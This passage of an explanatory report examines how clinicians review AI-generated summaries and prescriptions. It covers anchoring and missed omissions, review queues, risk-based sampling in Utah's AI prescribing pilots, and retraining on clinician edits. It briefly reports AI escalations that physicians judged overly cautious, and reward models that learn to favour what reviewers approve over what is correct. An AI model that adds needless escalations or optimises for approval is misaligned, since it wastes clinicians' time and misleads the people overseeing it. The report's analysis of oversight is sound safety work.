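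Clinicians in the trial also made the opposite mistake of not following good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the panel considered 716 of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. In at least 439 of those 716 cases, clinicians ignored or only partly followed good advice, even if the 716 included all 195 fully followed alerts and all 82 alerts with lower safety ratings.

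Excessive trust doesn't fully explain these clinicians' behavior, and effort may explain part of it. Harmful advice often concerned drugs, which take seconds to add to a plan, while responding to a red alert might require measuring vital signs. A reviewer in the clinic's pipeline faces a similar choice, because approving the summary takes one click, while checking it means opening the cardiology letter.

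### Why errors get past reviewers

A reviewer who sees a plausible draft before forming her own answer tends to adjust the draft instead of starting from scratch, which psychologists call anchoring. "Under cardiology follow-up, stable" sounds complete, so Dr Shah has little reason to wonder what the cardiologist prescribed.

Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. If 19 out of 20 summaries are fine, a reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 95% of the time and may go weeks without learning that she missed something. Frequent warnings don't solve the problem, because clinicians might begin to ignore them. Penda found this risk in testing when it set its alert thresholds too low.

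Even software has trouble detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that AI judges detected added or altered facts well but did little better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed. AI judges don't tire, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation for missed omissions.

Time pressure also discourages careful review. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and compared AI-drafted replies with real ones. They concluded that physicians may spend more time editing the drafts than they would writing replies themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). A physician who wants to save time may therefore have to leave some problems uncorrected.

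The timing of the review matters too. Penda first considered running its checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was uncomfortable, so Penda moved the checks earlier. The clinic should show Dr Shah the summary before she discusses the diagnosis with the patient.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who rarely does a task herself may get worse at judging how well a machine does it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern in their report of the Penda trial. They cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which examined whether endoscopists lose skill after exposure to AI.

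That study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused a decline. Changes in patients, staffing or workload can look like a loss of skill. A stronger test would randomly assign clinicians to regular periods without AI and compare their unaided performance over a year or more. Noticing a missing drug in a summary is also a different skill from finding polyps, so even a proven decline in finding polyps wouldn't show how quickly clinicians lose the ability to notice the missing drug.

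Clinicians may also learn from the AI. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits whose first AI response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Apparently they had started to avoid mistakes before an alert appeared. They may also have learned to write notes that avoid a red response, and the figure doesn't show how they would perform if Penda switched the tool off.

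The difference may come from who writes first. Penda's clinicians write their own notes and then get feedback. In the clinic's pipeline, the AI writes the summary, so Dr Shah gets much less practice at deciding what to include.

### Review screens that might catch more

Many designs could raise the catch rate, but there is very little evidence about how well they work at a checkpoint:

| Design | Measured effect | Time cost |
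|---|---|---|
| Reviewer answers before seeing the AI's answer | None known at a checkpoint | Up to a full reading of the record |
| Each claim links to its source | None known | Unknown |
| Questions about omissions | None known for clinicians | Unknown, but more questions take longer |
| Accuracy and confidence signals | None known at a checkpoint | Probably seconds |
| Second human reader | From about 33% to 57% of errors caught, by calculation from the simulated inbox | A second full review |
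| Software as second reader | Better notes in the Penda trial, no significant change in treatment failure | Median visit of 11 minutes with or without it |
| Planted errors | None known on alertness | One extra review for each |

Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer is the most direct remedy for anchoring, and it also produces a label that the AI's answer hasn't influenced. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues as evidence that structured ways of working with AI can improve diagnosis, whereas access to AI alone doesn't necessarily do so.

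A reviewer who reads the whole record and writes her own summary before seeing the AI's saves almost no time. The clinic could instead ask Dr Shah to list the patient's high-risk drugs from the medication list and outside letters before the AI's summary appears. That would take far less time and would probably have caught the apixaban.

**Links to sources.** A link beside each claim lets the reviewer check it quickly, which should help with invented facts and wrong doses. Links can't help with omissions, because a missing claim has no link, and they might make an incomplete summary look more reliable. The screen should therefore also list the documents that the summary doesn't cite, so that the reviewer can spot and open an uncited cardiology letter, for example.

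"Is this summary complete?" is probably a poor question for finding omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe AI judges that detected removed facts at close to chance even when instructed to check completeness. Detection partly recovered only when each fact in the transcript was checked against the note.

Clinicians may behave differently, but the same approach makes sense for them. The screen could list every drug, allergy and abnormal result in the record and mark any that are missing from the summary. An omission would then appear on its own line, such as "apixaban, cardiology letter, not in summary". This works only if the software that builds the list finds the drug, so it should use a separate process from the one that wrote the summary. Nobody can check every fact in a long record this way, so the clinic would have to limit the list to facts that could change treatment.

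**Accuracy and confidence signals.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registered randomized trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, tests showing physicians two signals, the model's baseline accuracy and a colour that indicates its confidence in the current case. The colour can help only if the model is more often right when it is more confident, and showing high confidence beside a wrong answer may be worse than showing no signal. In the Boston intake study, AMIE's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

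By a rough estimate, having a second physician review each draft in the simulated inbox would have raised the share of faulty drafts caught from 33% to about 57%. Each faulty draft got past 13 or 14 of the 20 physicians, so two chosen at random would both have missed it about 43% of the time.

This assumes that the second physician reviews the original draft without knowing the first one's decision. If she sees "approved by Dr Shah" at the top of the screen, that approval also anchors her judgment. Two physicians may also introduce more errors into correct outputs than one would, which the estimate leaves out.

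Software is a much cheaper second reader. In the Penda trial, the model cost an average of four US cents per patient. But the model may miss an omission even when given the whole record, so it would be most useful for comparing the record with the summary item by item.

Software can occasionally plant a known error in an output and record whether the reviewer finds it. This might keep reviewers alert, and it would let the clinic measure its own catch rate instead of relying on one from another country or a simulation. The software must reveal the error as soon as the reviewer decides, and must never release the altered output.

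A clinic needs about 96 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points. If it plants one in every 50 outputs, it needs about 4,800 outputs, so a small clinic could estimate the rate for all its reviewers together but not for each one. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, because a reviewer who catches every wrong dose may still overlook most omitted drugs.

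## Reviewer workload and the reduction of review over time

Most ways of raising the catch rate take more of the reviewer's time, and a clinic can run out of that time quite suddenly.

### How long a draft waits

Suppose drafts reach a single reviewer at random moments and she spends five minutes on each, on average. In the simplest model of such a queue, where review times also vary at random, the average wait before she opens a draft is

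*S* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

where *S* is the average review time and *ρ* is the share of her time that reviews take up. If she is busy 80% of the time, a draft waits 20 minutes. If she is busy 95% of the time, it waits 95 minutes, although she receives fewer than two extra drafts an hour (11.4 instead of 9.6).

These are long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts the day with an empty queue might finish work before waits get that long. The average waits would be half as long if every review took exactly five minutes.

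The clinic could shorten the 95-minute wait in several ways:

| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 95 minutes |
| Two reviewers share one queue with twice as many drafts | 46 minutes |
| She spends four minutes on each draft | 13 minutes |
| 30% of drafts skip review | 10 minutes |

If a clinic adds checkpoints without first counting the reviews they require, clinicians will probably spend less time on each review, for example four minutes instead of five, because doing so needs no new staff or policy decision. Shorter reviews may well lower the catch rate.

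Some hospital leaders doubt that clinicians can check everything. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* reports a panel discussion from April 2026. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there are too few people to do it. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said that keeping a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every instance, and that physicians won't check every summary and citation. He recommended calculating the extra work before introducing a tool. These are conference opinions, but the queue formula supports Pfeffer's recommendation.

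### Choosing what a clinician sees

Reviewing only some outputs shortens the queue, and the simplest way to choose them is by risk. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed risk-based rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Before renewing apixaban, the AI would ask about bleeding, planned procedures and newly started drugs such as anti-inflammatories. If the patient answered yes to any question, the request would go to a physician. The patient would also need a physician visit after about 90 days, then reviews twice a year.

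A rule like this depends on the patient's answers. A woman who doesn't think of naproxen as an anti-inflammatory might answer "no".

Choosing cases for review by model uncertainty is easy to automate because many models can produce a confidence score. This method fails when confidence doesn't predict accuracy, as with AMIE in the Boston intake study. A clinic should check how well the score predicts accuracy on its own cases before using it to decide which ones get reviewed.

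A third method, called learning to defer, trains a rule to predict when a clinician would do better than the AI. For each case *x*, the rule *r*(*x*) is 1 if the case goes to the clinician and 0 if the AI decides. Training looks for the rule, and often the AI model *h* as well, with the lowest average value of

(1 − *r*(*x*)) × *ℓ*(*h*(*x*), *y*) + *r*(*x*) × [*ℓ*(*m*, *y*) + *c*]

Here *y* is the right answer, *h*(*x*) is the AI's answer and *m* is the clinician's. The loss *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and *c* is the penalty for using the clinician's time, on the same scale. The best rule defers to the clinician when the AI's chance of error exceeds the clinician's by more than *c*.

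For example, suppose the AI has an 8% chance of being wrong about a case, and *c* is two percentage points. The case should go to a clinician who would be wrong 5% of the time, but not to one who would be wrong 7% of the time. An uncertainty rule would make the same decision in both situations. Learning the rule from data could also reveal that summaries of patients with letters from outside hospitals are often wrong, even when the model is confident.

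Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a deferral system called CoDoC on past British mammograms. Compared with the usual two readers, it produced 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The test used old records, so the clinicians' answers were already fixed.

Those answers might change in live use. A clinician who receives only difficult cases could become more careful or more tired, and one who sees the AI's draft may adopt its mistake. The rule also has to learn from cases that clinicians answered themselves, including those it would later leave to the AI. A fixed *c* doesn't account for the queue, although an extra case adds much more delay when the reviewer is 95% busy.

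Whichever method a clinic uses to select outputs for review, it should also send a random share of the rest to a clinician. Otherwise it can't tell what the method misses, and any model trained on the reviewed cases will learn from an unrepresentative sample.

### A large randomized test in breast screening

The strongest evidence for selective review comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomized about 106,000 women to two forms of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for higher-risk mammograms the AI also marked suspicious areas.

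Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet*, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative result.

| Outcome | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
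| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have harmed the women who had them.

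The trial mainly tested whether using AI would increase interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that range is an 18% increase, just under the 20% limit the researchers had set beforehand, so the result narrowly met their criterion. The range also includes no change, so the result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

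The MASAI trial supports going from two readers to one for lower-risk cases. It provides much less evidence about going from one reader to none, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The 44% reduction in workload refers to the number of readings, not the time spent on them.

### Utah's plan for prescription renewals

Doctronic's plan goes further and would eventually let most prescriptions go out without clinician review. A patient in Utah proves her identity online, photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and her condition. The AI then recommends a renewal or sends the case to a physician. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of about 190 drugs includes both apixaban and naproxen.

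The state waived some of its licensing rules for the pilot, under an agreement that all parties had signed by late October 2025. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
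2. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients, but the state has since changed the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot previously advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, and now each medication group advances separately after 250 of its own. The office must still approve the move to phase two.

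The new rule is much stricter. A total of 250 prescriptions across about 190 drugs averages little more than one per drug. A safe record with blood pressure tablets is also weak evidence of safety with blood thinners.

The agreement names several benchmarks, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no pass mark for any of them.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

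Out of every 100 requests, physicians agreed with about 66 renewals and wanted more information about six or seven. They thought about 19 escalations were appropriate and about nine were unnecessary.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

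The 97% figure is generous because a second opinion could only raise it. Nobody reports asking a second physician to review the renewals the first had approved, and she might have rejected some of them. A better comparison is in the state's slides for the medical board, where reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other (State of Utah). But if physicians often disagree about renewals, matching their level of agreement is a low standard.

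The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about something important, they could easily miss the omission too, as Dr Shah did when she saw only the summary.

Early safety reports were reassuring but limited. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident, according to the office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had little evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

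### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. Officials added that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and they invited the board to look at the data with them.

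Physician review is a reasonable defence of phase one if the reviewers catch most errors, but it doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, which are meant to remove that review. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an opinion article in JAMA Health Forum, raises a drawback that agreement rates can't measure. Physicians use expiring prescriptions as a reason to bring patients in and check on other health problems. Even when a renewal is correct, the patient can miss that visit.

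The state has since responded to some of the criticism by removing butalbital and flecainide from the drug list, setting up a working group with the board and beginning an independent review of Doctronic's data. On 5 October it also announced partnerships with outside evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*.

Doctronic was still in phase one in August 2026. Its 12-month agreement ran until late October, and the state says any extension requires a decision. No such decision appears in the department's headlines from 5 October to 4 November, so the pilot's current status is unclear.

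### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health launched a second kind of pilot in Utah on 5 October 2026. Its app scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses a cream or gel from a short list. Unlike Doctronic, it can start a new treatment. However, its drugs are less dangerous than Doctronic's, and it accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne.

According to HealthDay (2026), physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release. For the next 400 patients, they review all prescriptions weekly, after release. After that, they check at least 10% each month. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser put the second stage at about 500 patients, perhaps because he was including the first 100.

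According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two physicians review each prescription in the first stage. To move to the next stage, the AI's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the AI must miss no "hard stops", which are reasons why a patient must not receive the drug.

The board had a larger role this time. Nolla met with the board before approval, and a physician it chose oversees the reviews. This partly addresses the problem of a company's own staff deciding whether its product has passed. The early November articles by HealthDay and Holland & Knight report no results yet.

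### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review 100 cases and find no serious error. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result (0.97¹⁰⁰). By that standard, 100 clean cases are compatible with any true rate up to about 3%. (The 3.6% given earlier for AMIE's 100 conversations comes from a two-sided interval.)

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. In the simulated inbox they caught about a third, so the last column shows the limits at that catch rate:

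| Cases without a serious error | Highest compatible rate if reviewers catch all errors | If they catch one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% | 9% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% | 0.7% |

The table treats each patient as one case and uses Doctronic's original patient counts. Whether these limits are acceptable depends on the drug. A 1% rate of skin irritation from an acne cream might be acceptable, but a 1% rate of serious bleeding that a proper check would have prevented is not.

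Nolla's 95% threshold has a similar problem with small numbers. An AI with a true agreement rate of 93% has a 29% chance of agreeing with doctors in at least 95 of the first 100 cases, and one with a true rate of 96% has a 21% chance of falling short. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in Nolla's own tests, so it could miss the threshold by chance.

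The rule about hard stops may prove even less. If five of the first 100 patients have a hard stop, such as pregnancy, and the AI catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Simulated patients would be a better test, because nobody is at risk and the company can create as many as it needs. If the AI caught the hard stop in all of 300 varied simulated cases, the highest plausible miss rate would drop to about 1%, at least for patients like the simulated ones.

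### What a 10% sample misses

Rare faults can go unnoticed for a long time once physicians check only a sample. If a fault affects one case in 1,000 and physicians review a random 10%, the first affected case enters the sample after an average of 10,000 cases, when the fault has affected about ten patients. If reviewers catch only a third of the faulty cases they see, they first catch the fault after an average of 30,000 cases and about 30 affected patients. At a 5% review rate, the lower end of Doctronic's range, these averages double.

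A service with 1,000 renewals a month would take ten months on average to sample the first affected case, nearly the full length of Doctronic's agreement.

A clinic can catch some faults sooner with the same number of reviews by choosing cases more carefully. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners. With 100 reviews, physicians could check all 20 and 80 of the rest. They would then see the first case of any fault that affects only blood thinners, instead of the tenth on average, but they would review about 8% of the other renewals instead of 10%.

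### When full review should return

The Doctronic agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but it names no event that automatically returns the pilot to an earlier phase. A clinic should write such events down before it reduces review, when it has less reason to explain away a bad result. Sensible triggers include:

- a serious error or a missed hard stop
- a new model, prompt or source of patient data
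- a new drug or a new group of patients
- a sharp change in how often the AI approves or escalates cases
- more disagreements in the sample than a limit set in advance
- a backlog that keeps physicians from finishing the sample

A model's good review record applies only to the version that was reviewed. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians called some escalations too cautious. That might help patients, but the 91% agreement was measured on the version that escalated more.

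Suppose physicians review 100 outputs a month and normally disagree with 5% of them. A disagreement limit of ten a month would give a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the clinic would have only a 55% chance of reaching the limit in the first month, so it should also look at totals over several months.

The clinic can usually restore full review for only the affected drug or patient group, but a new model or an unexplained serious error may require it for everyone. At five minutes each, 100 reviews a month take about eight hours and 1,000 take about 83. A clinic that has reassigned its reviewers can't add 75 hours of review overnight, so it should stop automatic renewals and send patients back to ordinary care until enough reviewers are available.

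## Turning corrections into training data and model updates

Before a clinic cuts back on review, it can use the decisions its reviewers have recorded to improve the model, though some of those decisions are much more useful for this than others.

### What each validation can teach

| Validation | Example from the clinic | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Dr Shah accepts the summary after 12 seconds | The summary is probably acceptable |
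| Edit | She adds "Atrial fibrillation, takes apixaban" | Which words to change in this case |
| Reason | "Blood thinner missing" | A rule for other patients |
| Bare rejection | She clicks "reject" | Something may be wrong, but not what |
| Escalation | She can't tell whether the patient still takes the drug | The record may not contain the answer |

A reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a summary is correct. Suppose that 5% of summaries are faulty, and that the reviewer catches a third of those, as physicians did in the simulated inbox, but also wrongly changes or rejects 2% of the correct ones. Her approval then lowers the chance that a summary is faulty only from 5% to about 3.5%. Slightly more than half of the summaries she changes or rejects were correct to begin with.

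A fall in the number of edits is also hard to interpret. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) examined edits to AI-drawn organ outlines for 1,255 patients and found that clinicians edited less after an initial period. The clinicians may have learned which small errors are harmless, or become complacent.

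### Fine-tuning on the edited text

The simplest update is to fine-tune the model on the edited summary. Let *π*(*y*′|*x*) be the probability that the model writes the edited summary *y*′ given the record *x*. Training raises the average of log *π*(*y*′|*x*) over all recorded edits.

In 2023, Yao and colleagues trained a model on edited visit summaries, assuming that every clinician edit was a suitable target. Jeong, Byun and colleagues show why this is risky in *Actionable Feedback* (2026). They analysed 30,000 visits documented with a commercial AI scribe and estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one "ungrounded" edit, meaning one that adds or changes clinical content without support in the model's input. For example, a doctor may add something she noticed during the examination. Her edit can be correct and still be bad training material, because the model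 could reproduce it only by guessing. The estimate covers the assessment and plan, where doctors add their own judgment, so the share may be lower for history summaries.

Dr Shah's edit is partly ungrounded. The cardiology letter shows that the cardiologist prescribed apixaban, but Dr Shah learned from a phone call that the patient still takes it. A safer training target would be "prescribed apixaban (cardiology letter), confirm current use".

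Real edits of this kind aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own edited drafts, either with every edit kept or after software had reversed the ungrounded ones.

Training on the unfiltered edits made all three models' output closer to what clinicians had written but less faithful to the records. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a score for matching medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while a rating of factual accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Training without the ungrounded edits kept much of the improvement, with little or no loss of accuracy.

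Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary better grounded than the one from the model trained without filtering. In nine, they judged the summary from the model trained on grounded edits at least as well grounded as the original model's.

A stricter filter also removed edits that seemed to reflect personal taste, such as a preference for bullet points. The software was poor at recognising these, agreeing with experts on only 13 of 25 edits, compared with 18 of 24 when judging whether the content was clinical. Two of the three models also gained less from training with the stricter filter, so it probably discarded some useful edits. If Dr Shah is the only reviewer who opens outside letters, a filter might misclassify the drugs she adds as a personal habit.

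### Training the model to prefer the edit

Fine-tuning on the edited text ignores the draft. Preference training uses both, and the most common version is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a draft *y* and its edited version *y*′, the loss is

−log *σ*( *β* log[*π*(*y*′|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*′|*x*)] − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*|*x*)] )

Here *π*₀ is the model before this training, and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term inside the brackets measures how much more likely training has made the edit, and the second does the same for the draft. The loss falls as the first term increases relative to the second. A smaller *β* lets the model move further from *π*₀.

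At the start of training, both terms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the edit and halves that of the draft, the loss drops to about 0.63 with *β* = 0.1. Any text before the first change cancels out, so training concentrates on the apixaban line and what follows it. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so training can also lower it by making both versions less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls by a larger factor.

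Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared these methods on summaries and emails. A language model played the user, who had hidden preferences about style. Some simulated users corrected everything they disliked and others only part of it. The table shows how much editing a thorough user still had to do after training, relative to the length of the text:

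| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuning did badly on summaries with partial edits, because the edited text was still far from what the user wanted. DPO only needs the edit to be better than the draft, so it would suit a hurried reviewer who restores the apixaban but leaves two other omissions. However, when the edits were thorough, DPO made summaries worse than no training did. Models trained with it also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed this repetition before scoring.

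Misra and colleagues also mathematically analysed a third method, which trains the model to reduce the amount of editing. In the clinic, this method would treat the missing apixaban as a minor fault because it takes only one line to fix.

### Scoring each stage

A step-level reward model is a second model that scores the output of a single stage. The idea comes from earlier research on mathematical reasoning, in which people marked each step of a solution right or wrong. In the clinic, the reward model would read the record and the summary and estimate the probability *r* that the summary is acceptable. Each recorded verdict *v* is 1 if the reviewer accepted the summary and 0 if she changed or rejected it. Training lowers

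−*v* log *r* − (1 − *v*) log(1 − *r*)

If the reward model gives a rejected summary a 90% chance of being acceptable, the loss is 2.3. At 10% it would be 0.1.

The clinic could then generate several summaries for each patient and keep the highest-scoring one, or train stage one to produce summaries that score higher. This method can use even bare rejections, which provide no text to imitate. But the reward model learns what reviewers approve, which may differ from what is correct. If Dr Shah's 9:10 approval enters the training set with *v* = 1, the reward model learns to favour tidy summaries that leave out a drug. The clinic should train on her 11:40 verdict instead.

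### Changing the instructions instead of the model

A clinic can also act on a correction without retraining the model. It can add a line to the prompt, such as "list every blood thinner named in any letter", or write a fixed rule that checks for blood thinners. It can also store corrected cases and show the model the most similar ones when a new patient arrives. These changes take effect immediately, and the clinic can read and undo them.

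In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on old records. An AI agent proposes yes-or-no questions about a patient's notes, and a simple statistical formula turns the answers into a risk score. After each round, a small team of clinicians and data scientists spends one to two hours reviewing the result, then changes the agent's prompts, data or selection rules.

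One project predicted kidney injury after surgery. Its results are given as AUC, the chance that a patient who develops the injury gets a higher score than one who doesn't (0.5 is no better than guessing):

| Round | What the team changed | AUC, original period | AUC, later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Asked for surgical risks and more specific questions | 0.70 | 0.77 |
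| 3 | Required precise definitions and added medications | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The agent originally considered only the patient's characteristics, but the clinicians knew that the type of operation often matters more. Feng and colleagues suggest that the precise definitions improved the score in round three, but the improvement didn't appear in the later patients. Precise questions may still be useful, because different clinicians are more likely to answer them the same way.

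Clinicians can't always put their judgment into a prompt, though. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (*"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, 2026) worked with seven cancer research teams on extracting data from patients' notes. In 12 of 14 tasks, the clinicians had trouble getting a language model to reproduce their judgment, partly because their trust in a note depended on the context. For example, Dr Shah could easily tell a model to believe the cardiology letter over the medication list, but might not believe a letter that is two years old.

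### Which stage should learn from a correction

The clinic has checkpoints only after stage one and before release, so reviewers don't judge the diagnoses or the plan separately. If a reviewer changes the prescription, the mistake could have come from any stage or from the record.

Suppose Dr Shah had simply replaced naproxen with paracetamol and signed. The obvious training example for stage three would have the faulty summary as its input and the plan without naproxen as its target. Because naproxen was a reasonable choice given that summary, this example could teach stage three to withhold anti-inflammatories from any patient with a sore knee who sees a cardiologist, or to act on drugs that the summary doesn't mention. It would also give stage one, which made the mistake, no correction to train on.

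To find the source, the clinic can correct the summary, rerun the later stages and see whether the problem disappears:

| Summary | Plan after correcting the summary | What to train |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Acceptable | Stage one only |
| Wrong | Still includes naproxen | Stage one, and the later stage that still goes wrong |
| Correct from the start | Includes naproxen (no correction needed) | The later stage that went wrong |

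In the last two rows, a reviewer still has to check the list of diagnoses before blaming stage three.

Because outputs vary between runs, the clinic could run the later stages ten times with each version of the summary. If naproxen appears in nine plans based on the original and none based on the corrected version, the summary was almost certainly the cause.

Sometimes the problem is in the data. In another project, Feng and colleagues predicted brain injury in children who came to an emergency department after a blow to the head. The first version had an AUC of 0.92, but the team noticed that one of its questions was about a brain bleed, which doctors normally discover only from a scan. Many of the children had been transferred from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. The team removed children with existing scan results and fixed a question that depended on how doctors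 wrote their notes. The AUC fell to 0.90, which was probably a more realistic estimate.

The clinic has a data problem too. Training stage one won't add apixaban to the medication list, so somebody has to do that separately.

### Training on corrected and uncorrected inputs

As long as clinicians review every summary, stage three mostly receives corrected ones. If it trains only on those, it can learn that a patient whose summary lists no blood thinner doesn't take one. This assumption becomes dangerous once the clinic reduces review and more faulty summaries get through. Stage three's error rate under full review will also understate how often it makes mistakes afterwards.

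The clinic keeps both versions of each summary, so it can make three training examples from Dr Shah's correction:

| Stage | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| One | Full record | Summary that names apixaban |
| Three | Corrected summary | Plan without naproxen, with a blood count |
| Three | Original summary | Ask about blood thinners before choosing a painkiller |

The third target can't be "avoid naproxen because she takes apixaban", because the original summary doesn't support it, but the summary's phrase "under cardiology follow-up" does give stage three a reason to ask. A clinician has to write this target because Dr Shah's edit doesn't contain it.

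Too many examples of the third kind could make stage three ask every patient about blood thinners. The clinic could reasonably start by including faulty summaries at about the rate it expects after it reduces review. It should then test stage three separately on corrected and uncorrected summaries, because an average over both would hide poor performance on the faulty ones. Giving stage three direct access to the medication list and letters would also make it less dependent on the summary.

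### Retraining on corrected outlines

Outlines of organs and tumours are convenient training material because software can measure how much the AI's outline differs from the clinician's. *Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* describes HybridMS, a system that uses this difference to choose what to learn from. One of its measures is the Dice score, which is twice the volume two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, so a perfect match scores 1.

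A clinician's outline enters the retraining set if the Dice score is below 0.94, the largest gap is over 15 mm or the average gap is over 20 mm. The last limit has no effect, because any outline with an average gap over 20 mm also has a largest gap over 15 mm.

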